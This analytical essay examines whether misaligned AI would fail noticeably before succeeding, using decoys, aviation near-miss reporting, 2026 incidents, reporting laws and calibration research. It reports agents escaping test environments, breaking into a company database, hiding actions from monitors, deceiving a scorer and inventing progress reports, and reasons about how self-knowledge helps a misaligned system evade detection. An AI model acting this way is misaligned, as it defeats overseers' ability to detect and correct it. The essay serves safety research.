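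Developers could tell these cases apart with decoys, which are fake opportunities that look exploitable but do no harm. A system with better aims would leave the decoys alone, while one with only better self-knowledge would still take them. Decoys also make it more likely that a warning comes first. For the system with good self-knowledge, that chance rises from 5 to 51 per cent if overseers add one decoy for every real opportunity it could exploit and notice every attempt on a decoy. This assumes that the system can't tell decoys from real opportunities. Becoming more suspicious wouldn't help the system, since it would then pass up real opportunities as often as decoys. If it learned to recognize the decoys, the chance would fall back to 5 per cent.

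### What the calculation leaves out

The formula holds every quantity fixed until the first noticed failure or success, but real systems and their overseers learn between attempts. An agent that remembers an unnoticed failure can avoid repeating it, which lowers its FPR and makes a warning less likely. People can't learn from failures they don't notice, but they can improve security for other reasons and so lower *f*. After a first warning, they may close off the route the system tried, which makes a second warning more likely to precede a success than the figures for three warnings suggest.

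The calculation also treats every attempt as a complete success or a complete failure. An agent that copies half of the customer records before someone cuts its connection has partly succeeded, and the company has both a loss and a warning. Such cases would make warnings more common than the table implies, though some would come with serious harm. Some complete successes would also be limited and serve as warnings, such as when an agent keeps a secret administrator account for a month before the company finds and removes it.

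Detection (*d*) is unlikely to stay constant either. It may rise as companies improve their monitoring, or fall as systems get better at disguising failed attempts. It may also be lowest for the attempts that come closest to succeeding, since a system that can almost defeat a company's security may be able to delete the company's logs.

Finally, the formula describes a single system. When there are many systems whose errors differ, the first attempt tends to come from one of the more optimistic ones, which has a higher FPR than average, so a warning is more likely. The figures for a single system apply better to many copies that judge their chances in the same way. If those copies all had good self-knowledge, adding more would make the first decisive event happen sooner but would not make it more likely to be a warning.

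## Do people notice near misses and learn the right lesson?

The calculation of *W* counts a failed attempt as a warning as soon as someone notices it. But people can notice a failure and still draw the wrong lesson from it. Researchers have studied how this happens in fields with a longer record of accidents than AI, especially aviation and spaceflight.

### How aviation learns from accidents that didn't happen

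Airlines crash so rarely that they can't learn much from crashes alone. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that an industry that learns mostly from accidents has less to learn from as it gets safer. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from a handful of events. One method is to study a single event in great detail, so that one crash raises questions about the crew's training, the cockpit and the airline's schedules. Another is to treat an event that nearly happened as if it had happened.

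Near misses are valuable partly because there are so many of them. Suppose an airline network has about 100 near misses a year, of which one typically ends in an accident. If a new procedure doubles the danger, the network can expect two accidents a year. But even without the new procedure, two or more accidents would happen by chance in 26 per cent of years, so it would take years to detect the problem from accidents alone. Near misses would rise to about 200, which practically never happens by chance.

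Counting near misses to measure danger works only while a steady share of them turns into accidents and people keep reporting them. If pilots began to hide their mistakes, the count would fall even though the danger stayed the same.

The United States therefore tries to encourage reporting. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA also generally won't fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an unintentional violation that the pilot reports within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime. A pilot who misheard an altitude is therefore usually better off reporting it than staying silent. *Accident Precursor Analysis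 and Management* (National Academies, 2004) describes a Patient Safety Reporting System that hospitals have since modelled on the aviation one.

The reporting system depends on people who know what they did wrong and are willing to say so. AI agents have so far been poor at reporting their mistakes. None of the agents in the Hugging Face transcripts told a human what was going on. People at AI companies could report in their place, but they would first have to recognize the near miss.

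### Near misses that look like successes

Knowing about a near miss can also make people bolder. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and avoided failure only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one. Their ratings of the manager whose mission failed differed significantly from both.

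In the second set of studies, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on in bad weather. In one of these experiments, everyone read the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, according to Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 Harvard Business Review article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, reports that participants in the rover task were told there was a 95 per cent chance of a severe sandstorm, and that such a storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Three quarters of those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

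Both groups still put the risk of wheel failure at 40 per cent, so a lower estimate of the risk doesn't seem to explain this result, though a run of lucky escapes can be a good reason to lower one's estimate. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that near misses reduce the danger people feel without necessarily changing the probability they state. In terms of the attempt threshold, the near-miss group kept their estimate of *p* and accepted odds that the other group refused.

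Nobody knows how likely an AI agent's escape is to cause serious harm, so AI companies have to learn the risk partly from what happens. A standard rule for someone who starts with no idea of the risk is that after *n* harmless events, the next one has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of causing harm. The estimate falls from 50 per cent before the first escape to 20 per cent after three harmless ones. A company can reasonably feel somewhat safer, but 20 per cent is still far too high to accept if the harm could be serious. Reaching 1 per cent would take 98 harmless escapes, and the rule assumes that the agents don't become more capable in the meantime.

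### Was it luck or a safeguard?

How people think of a near miss affects how they respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes and storms at oil rigs. People who thought of a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions.

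People are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, according to AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals. They tend to see a near miss as a false alarm until something bad happens. Between 1990 and 2007, US airlines improved after accidents and after near misses whose dangers were obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs.

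March and colleagues noticed that a near miss can be evidence of both danger and safety. When a pilot swerves in time to avoid another plane, it shows that collisions are a real danger and also that pilots can avoid them. To decide which lesson matters more, investigators have to find out what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again.

Safeguards varied in how well they worked in the incidents of 2026. Automatic checks succeeded in removing Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, but only after other systems had run the code. The maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code was a less dependable safeguard, since a busy volunteer might have accepted it. No safeguard stopped Claude Opus 4.7 when it got into a real company's database. If the damage was limited, it was because of what the model happened to be looking for.

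Counting how far each attempt got helps to separate luck from good protection. Suppose a company has two safeguards and believes each will stop 90 per cent of the attempts that reach it. Out of 100 attempts, it expects ten to pass the first safeguard and one to pass both. According to its log, ten passed the first and five passed both, but those five found nothing worth taking. A manager who looks only at the results sees no harm from 100 attempts, and misses that the second safeguard stopped only half of what reached it and let through five times as many attempts as the company expected. One possible reason is that the two safeguards share a weakness.

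A safeguard that works can still reveal a problem with an AI system. If a burglar alarm scares off a burglar, the owner learns that the alarm works, but also that somebody wants to break in. Similarly, when a firewall stops an agent from leaving its test environment, the firewall has worked, but the agent's attempt is still a problem.

### Patching the behaviour that people saw

Developers may respond to a near miss without correcting its cause. Carlsmith worries that training may only teach a system to avoid detection, which could happen even if everybody agrees that a warning was serious. If a developer retrains an agent that used a stolen password, then repeats the same test and sees no theft, it still can't tell whether it has removed the cause. The developer would have to test the agent with other passwords, in other settings, and where the agent has reason to believe that nobody is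 watching.

Carlsmith also expects some developers to go ahead despite a warning. They may interpret the same evidence differently, expect a rival to overtake them or think their own safeguards are better. If ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of stopping after a warning, the chance that all ten stop is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Any developers that continue would also face fewer competitors.

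Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies could correct the cause even if they tried. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they compare AI with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They concluded that the fire probably started at a silver-plated copper wire, where a door had worn away the insulation next to a coolant pipe that tended to leak. They also knew that the fire was so deadly because the cabin contained pure oxygen and flammable materials, and because the crew couldn't open the hatch without first releasing the pressure, using controls behind the flames. NASA redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

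When an AI model misbehaves, by contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares think that its developer can't find the equivalent of the worn wire, because the model's internal workings come from training rather than design. The developer instead retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after reports linking it to psychosis and suicide. They compare AI researchers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was the poison.

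The comparison gives NASA slightly too much credit, because its review board never established exactly what started the Apollo 1 fire. NASA could still make another such fire very unlikely by removing flammable materials, changing the cabin air used on the launch pad and fitting a hatch that opened outwards in seconds. These changes help whatever causes the spark. AI developers can similarly restrict what an agent can reach without knowing why it misbehaves. But such restrictions may be less reliable than NASA's changes, because an agent that still has the same aim may look for a way around them.

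Researchers have some ways to find out what went wrong in AI systems. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. The reasoning models then explained what ChatGPT had done wrong. In one case, without asking or suggesting a backup, it had written a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only certain cells. In another, it had promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

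More capable reasoning models did better at this, so the method may improve as AI does. However, it finds the mistake in the conversation, not what in the model's training led to it. It also relies on users reacting to the mistake, so it would miss an agent that gave itself an administrator account without the user noticing.

### Would people shrug or act?

Yudkowsky and Soares think people have already ignored many warnings. AI systems have lied, cheated on programming problems and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the response has been, "more or less, a collective shrug". They blame this partly on how mild each sign was, since the escape attempts happened only sometimes and in artificial situations. Developers also have a motive to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves. Each new incident is only slightly worse than the last, so people may never feel that it is time to act.

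A larger shock could produce the wrong response. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies conclude that they must hurry to build better defences. They also argue that the riskiest research on viruses should have ended after the COVID pandemic, simply because many experts thought a laboratory leak might have started it, but such research largely continued. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. On this view, a warning mostly strengthens plans that people already have.

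Others expect repeated failures to provoke a strong response. Governments often refuse to act on a theoretical danger but act quickly once something has gone wrong, because politicians can defend a rule more easily with an event than with an argument. A series of failures is also harder to explain away than a single one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that much stronger action might eventually be justified, but that it would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

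How much repeated warnings help depends on why people dismiss them. If each incident has an independent 20 per cent chance of convincing a government, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten will. But if officials dismiss all ten for the same reason, such as that each happened during a test, ten incidents may be hardly more convincing than one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

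Events in the second half of 2026 tested both predictions. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations and some training, then announced further restrictions in October.

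| Response | What restarted, and when | Cause that the company named | Main changes announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Largest planned training run, 28 August | An unreleased model's escape from its test environment | More resources for safety |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its frontier models, 1 October | A configuration error that a model exploited | Offline environments, software repairs, tighter network limits, better monitoring and shutdown |
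| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations, about a month after they stopped | Weak operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour | Better containment and monitoring, practices for outside evaluators |
| Anthropic, October | Internet access stays off until Anthropic is confident that it can control and track its agents | Training environments that may have rewarded loopholes | Offline evaluations, tools that block such behaviour, isolated infrastructure |

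Both companies took the incidents seriously. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized actions by its agents. Its search for more cases suggests that it wasn't trying to forget the matter.

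But the pauses were short. The second one at OpenAI lasted 11 days, and Anthropic resumed external evaluations after roughly a month with stricter safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). The first round of changes at OpenAI also did not prevent the September escape, which came about three weeks after the company's largest training run restarted.

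### Did they change the models or only their surroundings?

A configuration error explains how OpenAI's model reached the internet in September, but not why it tried. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post from 23 October, describes how OpenAI then built an offline environment for training its models and protected it with several layers of isolation. These changes should make an escape harder, and they may well have been the most urgent ones, but they don't address why the model tried, so the next one may still try.

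OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environments. This produces near misses on purpose, while people are watching and can fix what they find. The agents found previously unknown faults in software that OpenAI uses and errors in how OpenAI had set up some of its own services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a weaker claim than saying that no such route exists. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told them it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this.

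Anthropic went further in naming faults in its models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed the summer's incidents on an operational security failure and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons toward the conclusion that lets it continue, as Opus 4.7 may have done when it decided that a real company was part of the exercise. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

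Anthropic had already described both problems in the reports it publishes about new models, yet they were still there when the models reached real computers. In this case, the difficulty seems to have been correcting the cause, or treating it as urgent, rather than noticing the problem. Alongside the improvements to containment and monitoring, Anthropic published early research into how such faults develop in training and planned an independent review with METR.

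By October, Anthropic had a more specific explanation. Its review of past activity had found agents exploiting software vulnerabilities, bypassing paywalls and, in one case, sending the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic linked this behaviour to flaws in its training environments, which could have led models to believe that finding loopholes would earn a reward. This explanation comes closer to identifying a specific fault, like the worn wire in Apollo 1, than Yudkowsky and Soares expected a developer to get. Anthropic could test this by training one copy of a model with the flawed environments and another without them, then comparing how often each looks for loopholes.

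The remedies UA.News lists still mostly concern what agents can reach and how closely people monitor them. Anthropic thinks that training models to behave in line with human goals is not yet enough for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. If that is right, restricting the agents is sensible, but the fault may remain in models that Anthropic goes on to use.

Moving agents offline also makes incident counts less useful as a warning. An agent that can't reach the internet can't attack a real company, so the number of incidents should fall even if the agent hasn't changed. Developers who count incidents could mistake this for better behaviour. To find out whether the models have improved, they would have to record what agents attempt offline, including attempts that fail. Agents trained offline may also learn, correctly, that nothing they touch there is real. If they carry that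 belief into a customer's office, they could make the same mistake that Mythos 5 made.

The record so far fits neither prediction well. The companies reacted within days or weeks to events that killed nobody, a response that Yudkowsky and Soares had given little reason to expect. But the companies mostly strengthened the barriers around their models, and OpenAI had resumed frontier training by October.

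### Which near misses must companies report?

When a company learns from its own near miss, its competitors don't automatically learn from it too. Several laws now require AI developers to report incidents, but these laws only partly cover near misses.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to report such incidents to the European AI Office. A near miss usually falls outside this definition because the harm didn't happen. A break-in that exposes personal data might qualify if it breaches EU law on fundamental rights, even if nobody suffers visible damage.

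The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets out how developers can comply. It gives them five days to first report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. The code's reporting deadlines apply to serious incidents, and it mentions near misses as a possible reason for a developer to reassess its own safety framework.

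California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. Two require a death or an injury, and the third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, can be a near miss.

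The Hugging Face attack might qualify as the fourth kind, because the agents tried to deceive their imagined scorer in a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But the deception also has to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. Opus 4.7's break-ins probably don't qualify, since they injured nobody and Anthropic hasn't reported that the model tried to deceive it.

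New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered many near misses, such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so its coverage of near misses is probably about as narrow as California's.

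Public databases accept more than these laws require. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms. The OECD's collection doesn't count them as incidents, but has a separate "AI hazard" category for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Both collections depend heavily on news reports. If the maintainer of the open-source project had quietly rejected the agent's code and AISI had published nothing, neither would have had anything to record.

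None of these arrangements works like aviation's. The laws make a company report on itself to a public authority that may penalize it, so the company has a reason to interpret the definitions narrowly. California protects employees who reveal serious dangers, but that protection doesn't give them a routine way to admit small mistakes. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) suggested that people who work in AI could learn from the Aviation Safety Reporting System. One obstacle is that only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a report about one of them would often be easy to trace even without names, whereas NASA can hide a pilot among many thousands of others.

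## Can systems be taught their limits, and would that make them safer?

After the incidents of 2026, AI companies mostly restricted what their agents could access. Developers could also train an agent to estimate its chance of success, so that it declines tasks it would get badly wrong. A prompt that tells a model to look for bugs can lower its confidence during a single review, but training changes the model itself, so its estimates could improve without a special prompt.

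### A score that rewards honesty

To train an agent's estimates, developers need a way to grade them. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives a forecaster the best average score for stating the probability they actually believe. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. Suppose an agent has a 30 per cent chance of success:

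- If it states 0.3, its average score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.
- If it states 0.9, its average score is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57.

The agent gets its best (lowest) average score by stating 0.3. If the true chance is *p* and the agent states *c*, its average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², which is lowest when *c* equals *p*.

Some rules that look just as reasonable fail this test. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, an agent with a 0.3 chance of success would get an average penalty of 0.42 by stating 0.3 and only 0.30 by stating 0. It would learn to state 0 for every job it would probably fail and 1 for every job it would probably complete.

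### Training on the outcome of whole tasks

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara used the Brier score to train an agent that does multi-step household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. At each step, it chose an action and gave its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed.

In each of 120 training rounds, the agent attempted each of four tasks six times. The training program labeled every step of an attempt with the attempt's outcome, success or failure. It graded each stated confidence against that label, compared the grade with the average for that task, and made the better-graded responses more likely in future. It also rewarded the agent for completing the task.

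Suppose two of the six attempts succeed. At the first step, all six look the same to the agent, so it scores best on average by stating a one-third chance of success. Later in an attempt that fails, the agent loses 0.64 for stating 0.8 and only 0.04 for stating 0.2.

Hathidara tried four versions of this reward and tested them on 128 new tasks from the same game. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent still completed about a fifth of its attempts.

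Each version of the reward added a small term to control how spread out the estimates were, so an agent didn't always score best by stating its true chance of success. In one version, this term favoured estimates near 50 per cent, and an agent with a 6 per cent chance of success would have scored best by stating about 18 per cent.

Much of the improvement came from learning that failure was common. The untrained agent's confidence averaged 48 per cent, although only 6 per cent of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Failed attempts run longer, so they contribute more steps. The trained versions' confidence averaged 8 to 16 per cent. As Hathidara points out, an agent that always stated the average success rate would have almost no calibration error, but its estimates wouldn't help anyone choose between jobs.

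The agent's ability to rank its chances of success improved less. Training raised its AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, mostly because it recognized hard tasks sooner. In a small test, Hathidara had the untrained agent give its single most likely answer, and it stated exactly 50 per cent at the first step of all 64 tasks. The trained versions could already tell harder tasks from easier ones at that step, though not very well.

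Some of the information about whether an attempt would succeed was probably in the model before this training. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, Hathidara measured how evenly the model, before the training, spread probability across possible next words. This measure predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.52 for the model's stated confidence, where 0.5 is chance. Kale, using probes, also found more information inside models than in what they stated.

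### What the trained agent still couldn't do

The agent was poor at telling a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task, and training did not reliably improve this. Its AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. Few tasks had both successes and failures, so the experiment could have missed a small gain. On the office network, such an agent might predict that date conversions often go wrong but fail to detect that today's is going wrong, so a supervisor couldn't rely on its confidence to decide when to stop it.

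The benefit was small even for choosing which tasks to attempt. If a supervisor had let each agent attempt only the half of the tasks it was most confident about early on, 35 or 36 per cent of those attempts would have succeeded, no more than before training. The experiment also didn't test whether better estimates prevent accidents, because the agent had to attempt every task whatever confidence it stated.

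Nobody has shown that the gain carries over to an environment unlike the one used in training. Hathidara repeated the method in TextWorld, another text game, but trained the agent again there. The retrained agent became slightly better at telling attempts apart in the first three steps. An agent rewarded only for completing tasks and for stating its confidence in the right format did about as well, so the calibration reward may not have caused the improvement.

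The average success rate is also the part of what an agent learns about its limits that is least likely to hold in other environments. An agent that has learned to expect failure in a difficult game may turn down office work it could do well.

### Asking before acting

An agent can avoid some mistakes without precisely estimating its chances of success, if it notices that a situation is unfamiliar and stops or asks for help. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees work by trying everything, which is fine only if every mistake can be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor instead.

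In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent tries to maximize the product of these chances, which is its chance of getting through all the rounds. This goal is demanding because an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand rounds.

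The agent never learns how risky its actions are, so it needs a way to apply what the mentor has shown it. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Specifically, they assume that copying the mentor's action from a situation at distance *d* lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* × *d*, where *L* is a fixed number.

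They prove that this assumption isn't enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of the rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough period, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into a great many regions, each with its own safe action. The agent never asks about most of them, so it has to guess there, and the small risks add up.

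The agent can do much better if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm tracks which policies have agreed with the mentor and usually follows one that has done well. It asks the mentor for help at random times to update this record. It also asks when it is about to take an action that it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation. Over time, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks for help. However, if the mentor is careless, the agent may be just as careless.

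*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also get useful work done. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that wrecks the server in the first hour gets no credit for doing well under the damaged conditions. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent again needs less and less help.

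These are proofs about an idealized agent, and Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, their limit on the questions asked in *T* steps grows roughly as

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)).

With ten numbers and a million steps, this is about 530,000, ignoring constant factors, so the agent could ask at more than half of the steps without breaking the guarantee.

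It must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar input, something nobody has built. On a network with a hidden midnight lock, for example, the agent would detect nothing that would prompt it to ask.

### An agent that asked too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested letting an agent ask a mentor for help in CoinRun, a simple video game. They trained the agent on levels where the coin it had to reach was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. The mentor was a second agent trained on the new levels.

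The first agent asked for help whenever it was unusually unsure which move to make. This helped it reach the coin more often, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked at the wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it first came across the coin in an unexpected place. Asking at random moments worked better. At best, a program that looked for unusual input did about as well as asking at random.

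To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained a program on the new levels to decide when to call the mentor. It did far better than the other methods. A version given the screen image called the mentor 11 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A similar version given only the first agent's internal activations called the mentor near ledges, wherever the coin was.

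The first agent therefore seems not to have represented the coin at all, because running right had always been enough in training. An agent can't notice a change in something it never learned to represent. An office agent that has never had to consider who else uses a server could miss the payroll system in the same way.

A language model has much more information about the world than a game-playing agent, so it should notice more. But it may still misinterpret what it notices, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took unfamiliar details as evidence of a simulation. A rule to stop and ask when in doubt would have helped only if the model had treated those details as a reason for doubt.

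### Fewer accidents, but also fewer warnings

A well-meaning agent that knew its limits would hand a risky conversion to a technician instead of ruining the birth dates. But a misaligned system could use the same self-knowledge to avoid the failed attempts that would expose it. Barkan and colleagues conclude that poor self-knowledge hinders today's agents but also limits several risks from misaligned ones.

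They estimated this effect with a simple model of an AI trying to escape its developers' control, in which programming tasks stood in for opportunities to escape. Many of the language models predicted their own success well enough that they would be about twice as likely to escape as a system that chose its opportunities at random. The estimate is rough because the tasks test whether a model can write correct code, not whether it can get past a monitor.

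The improvement Hathidara achieved would also matter if it carried over to such attempts. In the earlier example, the system can exploit a tenth of its opportunities and acts on half of that tenth, while people notice half of its failures. If its AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.79, the chance that a noticed failure comes before a success would fall from about 68 to 53 per cent.

Training with a proper scoring rule wouldn't force a misaligned system to be honest. The rule rewards honest estimates only when someone grades them, so the system could learn to make accurate estimates in training and later withhold them. It would also have no reason to ask a mentor for help with something the mentor would forbid.

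There is still a good case for improving self-assessment. Overconfident agents are causing accidents now, while a misaligned system that hides until it can win remains a possibility. The training can also take little compute, as one of Hathidara's runs took only about eight hours on a single chip. Even if nobody trained for it, future models will learn from their training text that language models tend to be overconfident, and Barkan and colleagues think this could help them correct their estimates. A developer that deliberately left its agents overconfident would probably have more accidents and gain only temporary protection.

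An agent that asks for help also gives people information before it causes harm. If it asks whether it may use a colleague's password, the company learns that the agent has found the password and is considering using it. Such questions could provide some of the information that people would otherwise get from the near misses that better self-assessment prevents, but only if the agent asks honestly.

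How to weigh the two effects depends on how likely misalignment is and how much a warning is worth. Let *m* be the chance that a system is misaligned, *a* the accidental harm that better self-assessment would prevent if it is not, *w* the fall in the chance of a warning if it is, and *h* the harm that a warning would prevent. Improving self-assessment is then worthwhile if

(1 − *m*)*a* > *mwh*.

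In the earlier table, going from moderate to good self-knowledge lowered the chance of a warning from 53 to 5 per cent, so *w* is 0.48. If *m* is 1 per cent, the improvement is worthwhile unless a warning would prevent more than about 200 times as much harm as the accidents cause. If *m* is 10 per cent, the threshold is about 19 times. A catastrophe could easily be that much worse than ruined records, so someone who takes misalignment seriously has reason to worry. But *h* also depends on how people respond to a warning, and it is much smaller if they only block the route that the system tried.

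The conflict would be milder if developers could teach an agent which office jobs it can do without also teaching it which actions would escape notice. These are different skills, and an agent could practise the first on ordinary work alone, but nobody knows how much improving one would improve the other. Barkan and colleagues suggest measuring models' confidence in tests where they try to get past a monitor, which would help show whether training on ordinary tasks improves both.

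### How much is a quiet record worth?

Developers could improve models' self-assessment and still account for the resulting loss of warnings. Evaluators would measure each new model's self-knowledge and, if it had improved, treat a lack of incidents as weaker evidence of safety.

Suppose evaluators start with a 10 per cent suspicion that a system is misaligned, and a year passes without an incident. If a misaligned system with poor self-knowledge would have had a 90 per cent chance of exposing itself in that time, their suspicion should fall to

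0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1 per cent.

If one with good self-knowledge had only a 20 per cent chance of exposing itself, the developer's suspicion should fall only to about 8 per cent. (This assumes that a well-meaning system would never cause such an incident.) In the second case, the developer would need other evidence, such as how the system responds to decoys, before relaxing its safeguards.

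The measurements would have to be hard to fake. A misaligned model could hide its self-knowledge by giving poor estimates when asked, so evaluators should also look at its decisions. In a version of the contract experiment, they could check whether a model mostly accepts the work it can do, whatever confidence it states. A model hiding its self-knowledge would then have to accept some losing contracts. It might do so in a test, but this would be harder to keep up in everyday work, where failures have real consequences.

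Only the first half of this approach has much evidence. Barkan and colleagues have shown that evaluators can measure self-knowledge and compare it across generations of models, and they recommend continuing to track it. They haven't tested whether a rise in self-knowledge on ordinary tasks predicts fewer warnings from a misaligned system. Evaluators would need to know this before deciding how much to discount a record with few or no warnings.

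Researchers could test this in a closed laboratory. They could give two copies of a model the same unwanted aim, train only one to predict its success on ordinary tasks, and offer both the same decoys, only some of which the model can exploit. If the trained copy failed less often before its first success, developers would have reason to add decoys or restrict a model's access whenever they improved its self-assessment. If the two copies failed equally often, training agents to predict their success on ordinary tasks would look much less risky.
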